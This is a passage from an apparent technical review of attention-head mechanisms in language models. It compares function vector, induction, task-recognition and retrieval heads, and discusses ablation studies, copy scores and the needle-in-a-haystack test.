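*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in three new models of about 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, and another was a "grown" model, which started training with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third was a "looped" model, which runs one block of layers twice each time it processes a text. In all three, with exclusion, removing FV heads did more damage to few-shot performance, while removing induction heads did more damage to token-loss difference.

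Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text, which shows why the two measures give different results. Removing 9% of heads by FV score raised the loss by a roughly constant amount after the first few tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so any damage that is equal at both cancels out. For example, if removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference doesn't change. If removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 at the 50th and 0.25 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.2. FV heads can therefore matter a good deal for predicting ordinary text and still barely affect token-loss difference.

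In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, even late in the text. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important for later tokens. These two models also lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one when Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads. How much a model relies on induction heads seems to depend on its design as well as its size, though Kapl and colleagues trained each design only once at each size.

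### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found that removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's result. They tested three Llama 3 models, two Qwen models and Yi 34B on seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative.

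Yang and colleagues divide few-shot learning into two parts. Task recognition is knowing which answers are possible, in this case "positive" and "negative". Task learning is working out which of them fits the new input. To find heads for each, they compared a head's output at the last token with the directions in the residual stream that raise the logit of each label. With *a* as the head's output, *u* as a label's direction, *y\** as the correct label and *P* as the projection onto the space that the label directions span, the scores are:

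$$\mathrm{TR}(a) = \lVert P a \rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TL}(a) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

The task-recognition score measures the size of the part of the output that concerns the labels. The task-learning score measures how strongly that part favours the correct label over the others, relative to the part's size.

Suppose the direction for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is correct. A head that writes (3, 3, 1) has a task-recognition score of √18, or about 4.2, because most of its output lies along the two label directions. Its task-learning score is 0 because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (1, 0, 4) has a lower task-recognition score of 1, but its task-learning score is higher, also 1, because its output along the label directions is entirely in the direction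 of the correct label.

Removing task-recognition heads and removing task-learning heads had different effects, as their definitions predict. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top task-learning heads reduced this share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%. The model still usually gave one of the possible labels, but was worse at choosing the right one.

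Yang and colleagues link induction heads more closely to task recognition than to task learning. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for task recognition but only around the top 50% for task learning. Removing them, like removing task-recognition heads, mostly stopped the model from giving valid labels.

The conflict with Yin and Steinhardt probably arises because the two studies define induction heads differently. Yang and colleagues used few-shot prompts rather than repeated random tokens, and added up each head's attention from the final colon to the labels in the examples. Induction heads and FV heads both attend to those labels, so their list of induction heads may include many that Yin and Steinhardt would class as FV heads. They also did not exclude heads with high FV scores before removing the induction heads. They cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding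 a strong overlap between the two kinds, but the reported overlap was between zero and 15%.

The study complicates the idea that an FV head carries "the task". Like FV heads, task-recognition heads attend to the outputs of the examples and are deeper in the model than the induction heads. The sum of their average outputs also restores classification accuracy when the model sees no examples. But vectors from task-learning heads generally worked better for writing a short film review with a given sentiment. A model may therefore use at least two groups of heads to get what it needs from its examples, in proportions that depend on the task.

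Task-recognition heads may still differ from FV heads. Researchers compute FV scores on prompts with shuffled labels, but in a classification task these prompts still show the possible labels. A head that conveyed only the set of labels could already do so on a shuffled prompt, so patching in its output from normal prompts might add little. Settling this would require computing all of these scores for the same heads, using random tokens for the induction score.

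### When each kind appears in training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the seven Pythia models through training, using eight intermediate checkpoints. Each model trains for 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens), within the first 1% of training, then levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens), about 11% of the way through, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

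These times are approximate, because there were few checkpoints and the start of a gradual rise depends on the threshold. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction appears in Pythia 1B at about 6 billion tokens, using a test that requires a head to exceed 50 times a uniform baseline. The order seems more certain than the exact times, since Kapl and colleagues also saw FV heads emerge later than induction heads in models with different training data and architecture.

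Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to improve around when induction heads appeared, well before step 16,000. The FV heads of the finished model therefore can't easily explain the first gains. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produced the initial rise and FV heads the later improvement. Their ablations don't test this because they were done only on finished models.

Many of the heads that ended up in the top 2% by FV score had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores gradually declined as their FV scores rose. In Yin and Steinhardt's summary, FV heads evolve from induction heads, but never the reverse.

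Of the heads chosen at the end of training, many FV heads had earlier scored high on induction, but none of the induction heads had earlier scored high as FV heads. Some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, and many induction heads kept high induction scores and never developed high FV scores.

The order of appearance could by itself produce much of this asymmetry. A head that became an induction head at step 1,000 and stayed one could not have been an FV head first, because there were hardly any at that point. Only a head that became an induction head late in training could show the reverse change. Such heads may exist, since *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that the set of induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE changed substantially during training, as some heads joined and others left. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), which sorts heads into a different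 set of roles, also found heads switching in both directions. Neither result directly contradicts the Pythia finding, but they make it less likely that heads generally develop in only one direction.

This turnover also means that a falling induction score can't by itself show that a head is becoming an FV head, because some of the heads that lost the induction pattern had been among the strongest. A better test would compare how often former induction heads become FV heads with how often other heads at the same depth do.

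### Are induction heads a precursor or an ingredient?

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain why the scores are related. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. Under this conjecture, a model learns induction first because it is simpler. Some heads then develop the FV mechanism, which is better at few-shot tasks, and gradually stop performing induction. In support of this, many FV heads have induction scores early in training that later decline, no heads change from FV heads to induction heads, and removing induction heads from a finished model has little effect.

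The main evidence in Yin and Steinhardt's data against the idea that FV heads need an induction stage is that some of them never had high induction scores. If those heads could form without an induction stage, not every FV head needs one. The model as a whole might still need one if its first FV heads had to develop from induction heads or depend on them. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

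In a related test, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally and the other with a method they call HAPAX, which leaves out the loss on any token that induction could predict from earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss and most of the training signal for learning induction.

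The method greatly weakened induction but did not eliminate it. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, while in the HAPAX model only one did. At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model with the same number of tokens left out at random. It scored 93.5%, so the drop did not come simply from having fewer tokens to learn from.

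FV heads formed in the HAPAX model anyway, and removing them damaged few-shot performance more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. On 34 tasks whose answers can't be copied by induction, such as naming a country's capital, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% with five examples, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the HAPAX model outperformed the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Both models learned to do these tasks at about the same point in training.

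This is fairly strong evidence that a model doesn't need the usual burst of strong induction heads before it can develop FV heads. A weaker version of the conjecture could still hold, in which heads that already do induction are convenient starting points when they are available. One strong induction head remained, so a small amount of induction may also have been enough. The main comparison used one training run per method, though extra runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter version showed similar trends.

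The same experiment supports the distinction between few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference, which mostly tracks copying. Token-loss difference showed its usual sudden rise in the ordinary model, but it got worse during training in the HAPAX model even as few-shot ability developed. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model too.

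Copying matters for some few-shot tasks. When the task was to pick the first of three listed items, the ordinary model scored 94.9% and the HAPAX model 19.1%. Yin and Steinhardt's 45 tasks include several of this type as well as tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, so induction may matter more for some tasks than the average suggests.

Yin and Steinhardt's second conjecture is that an FV head combines induction with some other mechanism. On this view, heads keep their induction role and add a second one, and their induction scores fall because their attention now has to serve both. This would explain why FV and induction scores are correlated in finished models. It fits less well with the ablations, because removing FV heads outside the top 2% by induction score still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. If induction were an essential part of the FV mechanism, those heads should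 matter less.

That objection is weaker than it appears. Yin and Steinhardt describe the heads they removed as having low induction scores, but their exclusion rule only requires the heads to be outside the top 2%, so a head at the 92nd percentile for induction could be among them. To test the second conjecture properly, researchers would need to compare the damage from removing FV heads with average or below-average induction scores to the damage from removing FV heads nearer the top of the induction ranking.

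The scores could also be related because both mechanisms depend on earlier heads that pass information from one token to the next. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, removing the top two previous-token heads reduced few-shot accuracy to nearly zero. They also took an early layer's output, containing previous-token information, from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training. Some heads thus seem predisposed from the start to use this information. They might perform induction early in training and take on another role later, even if the later role doesn't require induction to develop first.

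Finally, FV heads may perform a kind of induction that the standard score can't detect. The score counts only exact repeats of a token, but a head could also continue an abstract pattern. After examples such as "lamp ox lamp", which have the form ABA, it could help complete "seven blue" with "seven". *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these "symbolic induction" heads largely coincide with the heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.82), and tests the connection in Gemma 2 2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA patterns and from 11% to 89% on ABB patterns. If the vector supplies what the symbolic induction heads normally contribute, removing those heads should not lower accuracy while the vector is present. When seven of them were removed, accuracy stayed at 89%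 on ABB but fell to 65% on ABA. The vector therefore seems to replace their contribution fully on ABB but only partly on ABA.

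## Retrieval heads: heads that copy facts from a long text

When a few-shot prompt leads a model to name a country's capital, the function vector heads supply the task, but the name of the capital usually comes from what the model learned in training. For other questions, the answer is only in the prompt, such as the notice period in a long contract. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that copy such answers from the prompt and named them retrieval heads. A revised version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Both versions use the needle-in-a-haystack test to find the heads.

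### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Greg Kamradt released the test in November 2023 as an open-source program, *Needle In A Haystack*. The tester hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. One standard needle is a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park, in sunny weather, as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. The tester repeats the test with haystacks of different lengths and the needle at different depths. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo could reliably extract statements only from the beginning or end of the text.

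The needle-in-a-haystack test is useful for studying attention heads because the researcher knows exactly which tokens contain the answer. Wu and colleagues used needles unrelated to the haystack and checked by hand that the models could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the needle.

The test is now easy for models, partly because the needle is so conspicuous. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 24 model configurations all scored at least 99.4% on texts of about 500 tokens, in which the needle was an artificial sentence about a "magic number". Because such a sentence stands out, the scores overstate how well a model recalls ordinary details. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) describes a related problem in Hunyuan-A13B, whose needle score stopped improving during long-context training while the probability it gave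 to the right answer was still rising. A head that does well on this test by copying an out-of-place sentence word for word may not be the head that finds a detail that blends in.

### The copy score

As the model writes its answer, Wu and colleagues record which earlier token receives the most attention from each head. A head copies a token if it meets two conditions:

1. The token that the model is generating belongs to the needle.
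2. The head's most attended position is inside the needle and contains that same token.

The copy score for one run is the share of the needle that the head copies. With *k* as the needle's tokens and *g* as the tokens that head *h* copies, it is:

$$\mathrm{copy\ score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues call this the retrieval score, but other researchers have since given that name to different measures.

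Suppose the needle is "Nora hid the spare key under a green clay pot", each of its ten words is one token, and the model repeats it correctly. At seven of the ten steps, the head attends most to the needle word that the model is generating. At "the", it attends most to the first token of the whole text. At "a", it attends most to an "a" in the haystack, outside the needle. At "green", it attends most to "clay", which is in the needle but not the word being generated. The head has copied seven of the ten tokens, so its score is 0.7.

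The score also depends on whether the model answers correctly. If the model had written "Nora hid the spare key in the garage", only five of the needle's words would have appeared in the answer, and no head could have scored above 0.5. Low scores across a whole model may therefore mean that it failed the test rather than that it lacks heads that can copy.

The copy score counts only the most attended token, so a head that gives 30% of its attention to the right word and 35% to the first token of the text gets no credit. Like the induction score, it measures only attention, so a head can get full credit without contributing anything to the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score may also miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for instance when the model paraphrases.

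### The test grid and the cut-off

For each model, Wu and colleagues used three sets of question, needle and haystack. They ran each set at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at ten depths from the start of the text to the end, for a total of 600 runs per model. They averaged each head's score over the runs and classified a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

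The results seem fairly stable, even with only three needles. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on long texts, the ranking of the top heads changed at first but settled with more runs. In Mistral 7B, the same heads passed with 100 needles as with ten. According to the documentation for the code that Wu and colleagues released, *Retrieval Head* (2024), texts of up to 5,000 tokens are enough to find the strongest heads.

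Wu and colleagues explain the 0.1 cut-off as meaning that a head copies at least 10% of the time, but heads that behave differently can have the same average score of 0.1. One head might copy a single word of a ten-word needle in every run, while another might copy the whole needle in one run out of ten and nothing in the rest.

### How many heads pass

Wu and colleagues scored the heads of 11 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, with between 6 billion and 34 billion parameters in most cases. They included base models, chat models, models with extended context and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. The shares were similar throughout:

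| Copy score | Share of a model's heads |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 45–73% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 25–52% |
| Above 0.1 | 3–6% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.1–0.8% |

Even Llama 2 7B, which had no special training on long texts, has retrieval heads. Heads' retrieval scores correlate strongly between a base model and its further-trained versions, but barely between models from different families.

The paper's best-known claim, that under 5% of heads are retrieval heads, appears with two different cut-off scores. The abstract applies it to all retrieval heads, defined by a cut-off of 0.1. A figure caption in the 2024 version applies it to heads that score above 0.5. The 2025 caption changes the number to under 1%, but gives an example in which 3.2% of the heads in Llama-2-7B-80K retrieve more than half the time.

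This example must be wrong, because in the released scores only six of Llama-2-7B-80K's 1,024 heads (about 0.6%) score above 0.5. The 3.2% fits the share above 0.1. So about 5% of heads score above 0.1 (as many as 6% in some models), and under 1% score above 0.5. Scores also fall steeply, from 0.94 and 0.92 for the top two heads in Llama-2-7B-80K to 0.56 for the sixth and 0.40 for the tenth.

The cut-off matters at least as much in newer models. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, ran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B and found 40 heads that passed the 0.1 cut-off, about 4% of the total. After pilot experiments, they lowered the cut-off to 0.05 for Qwen3 8B and two Olmo 3 models, and found 79 heads in Qwen3 8B.

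An undocumented detail of the code affects the count too. As Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, discovered, it puts a marker that normally opens a text directly before the needle. They scored Llama 3.1 8B with and without this marker and counted the heads in each range of copy scores:

| Needle | Score of 0 | Up to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
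|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 684 | 298 | 38 | 4 |
| Without the marker | 727 | 263 | 32 | 2 |

Removing the marker reduced the number of heads scoring above 0.1 from 42 to 34. Singha Roy and colleagues suspect that some heads, such as layer 8, head 1, were finding the marker rather than the answer. But that head's score fell only from 0.53 to 0.45, so most of its copying did not depend on the marker. The top head's score hardly changed, from 0.899 with the marker to 0.895 without it. Singha Roy and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5, which leaves two retrieval heads in a model where Ma and Okazaki count 40.

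### Always-active and context-dependent heads

Wu and colleagues measured activation frequency, the share of runs in which a head copies at least one token of the needle, to separate heads that copy consistently from those that copy occasionally. A head that copies one token out of ten in every run and a head that copies every token in only one run out of ten both have a copy score of 0.1, but the first has an activation frequency of 1 and the second has 0.1.

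Wu and colleagues count 12 heads with an activation frequency of 1 in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K, the only two models for which they give this count. These heads copied something in every context tested, though not necessarily the whole needle. Whether the other retrieval heads activate depends on the content. With the San Francisco needle, some heads copied only the words about the sandwich and others only the words about the park.

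Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same two conditions to each generated token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The set of copying heads changed quickly, with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.28 between one token and the next. In Qwen3 8B, 415 of 1,152 heads copied at least once. These numbers fit the 2024 results, in which a quarter to a half of all heads scored above zero but no higher than 0.1.

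Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses most of this activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average Jaccard overlap between the heads active at a step and the top 20 heads overall was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100. But even if a list of 100 contains all 13 active heads, the overlap is only 0.13, so 0.12 means that nearly all of the active heads were in the top 100. The overlap of 0.35 means that about eight or nine of the 13 were in the top 20. The fixed ranking seems to capture the right pool of heads, although it does not show which of them will copy a particular token.

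Ablation is more effective when it targets the heads that are active at each step. Lin and colleagues ran the model once at each step to see which heads copied, masked those heads, and generated the token again. This reduced needle accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B far more than masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list. Other heads partly took over, including four to seven from the top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero once 20 active heads were masked. The comparison gives the step-by-step method an advantage, because it uses the token that the model is about to produce to select which heads to mask.

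### What happens to the needle when the heads are masked

In their ablations, Wu and colleagues masked heads in order of copy score and compared the damage with that from masking the same number of random heads. They ran new needle tests that they had not used to choose the heads. Their code masks a head by zeroing either its attention weights or its query. These ablations differ slightly because a head with no attention weights outputs nothing, while one with an all-zero query would attend evenly to the whole text and output an average.

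In Llama-2-7B-80K, masking the top 20 retrieval heads reduced the needle score to 63.6, while masking 20 random heads left it at 94.7. According to the 2024 version, masking about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of the total, lowered scores below 50 in all three models tested (Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral 8x7B). Wu and colleagues also found that masking retrieval heads did more damage than masking random heads in Jamba, which combines attention with another way of processing sequences.

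Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found an even clearer contrast in OLMo 2 7B, using a simplified score based on attention alone. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, which the model could not have guessed or memorised. Masking the 87 heads that passed the test reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. The contrast also appeared in a Qwen model.

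These experiments are strong evidence that models need retrieval heads to repeat a needle. They are weaker evidence about how much each head contributes, because they remove dozens of heads at a time and the ranking used to select those heads does not measure their output. The evidence would also be more convincing if the random heads used for comparison were matched by layer and attention pattern.

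### Three kinds of error

A model with its retrieval heads masked still writes fluently. Asked what to do in San Francisco, it may recommend going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of error, using examples rather than counts:

- **Incomplete retrieval.** The model gives part of the needle and leaves out the rest, for instance by mentioning the park but not the sandwich.
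- **Hallucination.** The model invents an answer. The retrieval heads then attend mostly to the first token of the input.
- **Wrong extraction.** The model copies something irrelevant from the haystack. This can happen with no heads masked, when the retrieval heads are active but attend to the wrong sentence.

The attention to the first token during a hallucination occurs because a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant. Many heads put this spare attention on the first token, known as an attention sink, which contributes little to the output.

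Incomplete answers usually began to appear once Wu and colleagues masked the heads with scores above 0.4, which in Llama-2-7B-80K are only about the top nine. Hallucinations became more common as they masked more heads. Wu and colleagues suggest that each head holds a piece of the needle, so the weaker heads can supply only part of it when the strongest are masked. This fits the finding that different heads copy different phrases.

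Wu and colleagues also conclude that the activation of retrieval heads explains whether an answer is faithful to the text or invented. Part of this is true by definition. A head counts as active only when the model generates a token from the needle, so if the model invents an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge, no head can count as copying those words. Where the heads attend is better evidence, because a head could attend to the needle even while the model wrote something else. Still, this evidence does not show whether the heads caused the error by missing the needle or an earlier part of the model failed to direct them to it.

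### Questions about real documents

Wu and colleagues used a single model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, for their tests on other tasks. One of these tasks was extractive question answering, in which the answer is a piece of information from a document. They took paragraphs from news articles too recent to be in the model's training data and had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each. They scored the model's answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100.

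| Heads masked | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 |

Wu and colleagues report drops of 9.2% when 50 retrieval heads are masked and 23.1% when 100 are masked. These figures are differences in F1 points from masking random heads instead. Compared with the intact model, the drops are 8.2 and 23.4 points. The effect is smaller than on the needle test, where masking 50 heads was enough to halve the score in other models. With 100 heads masked, the model still kept more than half of its original F1, so it must have another way of finding the answers, or of guessing them.

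Ma and Okazaki tested whether retrieval heads could be used to improve a model. They generated answers with the retrieval heads intact and with them masked, then trained the model to prefer the intact version's answers. On HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, this raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7. Masking random heads instead raised it to 47.0, so more than half of the gain depended on masking retrieval heads specifically. In Qwen3 8B, however, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at that length.

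### Chain-of-thought reasoning and direct answers

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on reasoning. The model answered questions either directly or after writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts). Scores are accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU, and F1 for MuSiQue.

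| Task | No heads masked | 50 retrieval | 50 random | 100 retrieval | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, direct | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, direct | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, chain of thought | 11.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| MuSiQue, direct | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 12.5 |

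Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on retrieval heads because each step has to refer back to the question and earlier steps, while direct answers rely on knowledge stored in the MLPs. Their examples of errors support the claim about chain-of-thought reasoning. In one problem, a customer buys three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model got the cost of the shorts wrong and left the shoes out of the total.

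The numbers are less clear-cut. GSM8K shows the largest effect on chain-of-thought reasoning, but the intact model gets only 2.5% of its direct answers right, so they can't be used to tell whether masking matters. Masking random heads also does a lot of damage to chain-of-thought answers, and with 100 heads masked it cuts GSM8K accuracy by more than half. A long answer gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong, whichever heads it has lost. Masking retrieval heads instead of random ones lowers GSM8K accuracy by a further 12.3 points with 50 heads and 19.3 with 100. On MMLU this extra drop shrinks from 11.5 points to 4.5, and on MuSiQue it is under five points in both cases. The best evidence that direct answers can survive masking comes from MMLU, where direct-answer accuracy starts at 57.0% and barely changes.

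Later studies found similar harm to reasoning in other models. *AttentionInfluence* (2025) reports that masking the 5% of attention heads with the highest retrieval scores significantly impaired reasoning, while masking random heads from the other 95% had a minor effect. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), masking 25 retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B reduced performance across several multilingual tasks, and masking 25 random heads made almost no difference on average. With 50 or more heads masked, most of the damage came from the model missing information in the question, which then disrupted its chain of thought.

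Masking retrieval heads can also hurt performance when the model answers directly. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it did so on news questions that asked for a piece of information rather than reasoning. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found the same effect in a model that takes both images and text, using a different score to choose the heads. Across four reasoning benchmarks, masking them lowered accuracy by an average of 38.8 points with chain-of-thought reasoning and 24.3 points with direct answers. Masking seems to do more harm when the model has to take more of the answer from the prompt, and writing out the reasoning increases how much it has to take.

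## How retrieval heads relate to induction heads and function vector heads

Retrieval heads and induction heads both attend to an earlier token and copy it, but researchers identify them with different prompts. The induction score uses repeated random tokens, while the copy score uses a fact hidden in a long ordinary text. A head with a high copy score might therefore just be an induction head operating on a long text.

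### What an induction head would score on the needle test

The definitions of the two scores answer part of this question, though the argument below is inferred from those definitions and is not a published measurement. Suppose a model answers by repeating a ten-token needle word for word.

1. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
2. Once the model has written the first needle token, that token is the current one. It also occurs earlier, in the needle, where the second needle token follows it.
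3. The model writes the second needle token next. The head's most attended token is then inside the needle and matches the token that the model is generating, which is all that the copy score requires.
4. The same thing happens at every later step, up to the tenth token.

An induction head can copy nine tokens of a ten-token needle and score 0.9 without using the question. For a needle of *n* tokens, the highest score induction can reach is (*n* − 1)/*n*. With 20 tokens that is 0.95, so even the top head's score of 0.94 in Llama-2-7B-80K could in principle come from induction alone.

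The argument only works if the head attends to its target more than to any other token. Some heads do, at least on random tokens. In Llama 3 8B, about 3% of heads have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more and some reach 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Attending to a needle in a long text is harder, and a pure induction head would lose some of its retrieval score in several places.

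A head that only does induction would miss the first needle token, because the current token is then the last one in the prompt, perhaps a colon, and the needle did not follow a colon. Something else in the model has to use the question to find where the needle starts. A head that reliably copies the first token is doing more than induction, but the copy score doesn't show this because it weights all needle tokens equally.

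Common words are another difficulty for a head that matches only the current token. The needle "Nora hid the spare key under a green clay pot" contains "the" and "a", which also occur many times in the haystack, followed by other words. When the current token is "the", such a head cannot distinguish "spare" from the other words that have followed "the". It would probably miss "spare" and "green" as well as "Nora", which would lower its score to 0.7. A head that matched the last two tokens, "hid the", would get "spare" right.

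The wording of the question matters too. If the question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", the model may begin its answer with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is". Most of these words appear earlier in both the needle and the question. A head that attends to the copy in the question gets no credit, because only attention to the needle counts. But ending the prompt with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" could help an induction head find even the first word of the answer.

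Strong induction heads should therefore have copy scores well above the usual cut-off of 0.1, though often well below 0.9. But a head that finds the needle from the meaning of the question could have a high copy score and a low induction score. Scoring the same heads both ways would test this. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40 heads pass the copy-score cut-off. If the two roles were unrelated, the top 31 induction heads (3% of all heads) would include only about one of those 40.

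### Choosing retrieval heads by their induction scores

No published study seems to compare retrieval heads with induction heads and function vector heads across several model families. Researchers have mostly described the relationship in words. Wu and colleagues took the idea of retrieval heads from induction heads and from CopyNet, an older neural network that copied words from its input to its output. They reasoned that if induction heads account for in-context learning, other heads might account for retrieval by copying only what is asked for.

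Bayram calls induction heads and retrieval heads "related but distinct". On this view, an induction head responds to local repetition, while a retrieval head retrieves a distant passage needed to answer a question, and the two sets of heads need not be the same. The contrast in distance is doubtful, because the definition of an induction head doesn't limit how far back it can attend. The contrast in purpose is clearer, but the copy score tests it only at the first needle token. Bayram's test measures this contrast better because it records where each head attends at the answer position, before the model has written any of the passphrase. A pure induction head has nothing to match at that point, so it should fail Bayram's test even if it would pass the copy-score test.

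*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that "retrieval heads" and symbolic induction heads have largely unrelated scores. These retrieval heads look up the word that an abstract symbol stands for in patterns such as ABA. They are a different type from the retrieval heads that copy needles, so the comparison could easily mislead a reader.

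The closest thing to a test comes from work on saving memory. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a KV cache, which grows with the text. *RazorAttention* keeps the full cache only for what Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call retrieval heads. The other heads keep the first four tokens and the most recent 4,000 (or the most recent fifth of the text, if that is more), and a single averaged token replaces the rest.

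Tang and colleagues choose the retrieval heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens, for example 2,500 of them, four times in a row. They calculate each head's induction score and its echo score, which is its attention to the earlier copy of the current token. In "lamp seven ox blue lamp", the induction score at the second "lamp" measures attention to "seven", and the echo score measures attention to the first "lamp". For models that encode word order with rotary position embeddings, as Llama and Qwen do, they keep the top 14% of heads by induction score and the top 1% by echo score. With grouped-query attention, they keep a whole group if any head in it qualifies.

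This selection involves no needle and no question, yet the chosen heads preserve nearly all of the needle performance of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat:

| Heads with the full store | Needle score |
|---|---|
| Top 5% by induction, top 1% by echo | 69.54% |
| Top 8% by induction, top 1% by echo | 78.40% |
| Top 11% by induction, top 1% by echo | 84.55% |
| Top 14% by induction, top 1% by echo | 86.59% |
| All heads | 87.05% |

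Tang and colleagues also tested questions about documents. The score was 46.9% when every head had the full store, 45.5% when only the chosen heads had it, 40.7% when random heads had it and 40.8% when none did. The chosen heads recovered about three-quarters of the loss, and random heads recovered none. Heads with high induction scores account for much of the model's ability to retrieve information from earlier in a long text.

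The heads that Tang and colleagues keep are not necessarily the same as Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads. Tang and colleagues keep 15% of heads, about three times the share that usually passes the copy-score cut-off, so their list could include most retrieval heads even if the two rankings were only loosely related. When they kept 6%, which is closer to that share, the needle score was still 17.5 points below normal. The needle experiment also lacks a comparison with random heads, and every head could still attend to a needle in the most recent part of the text.

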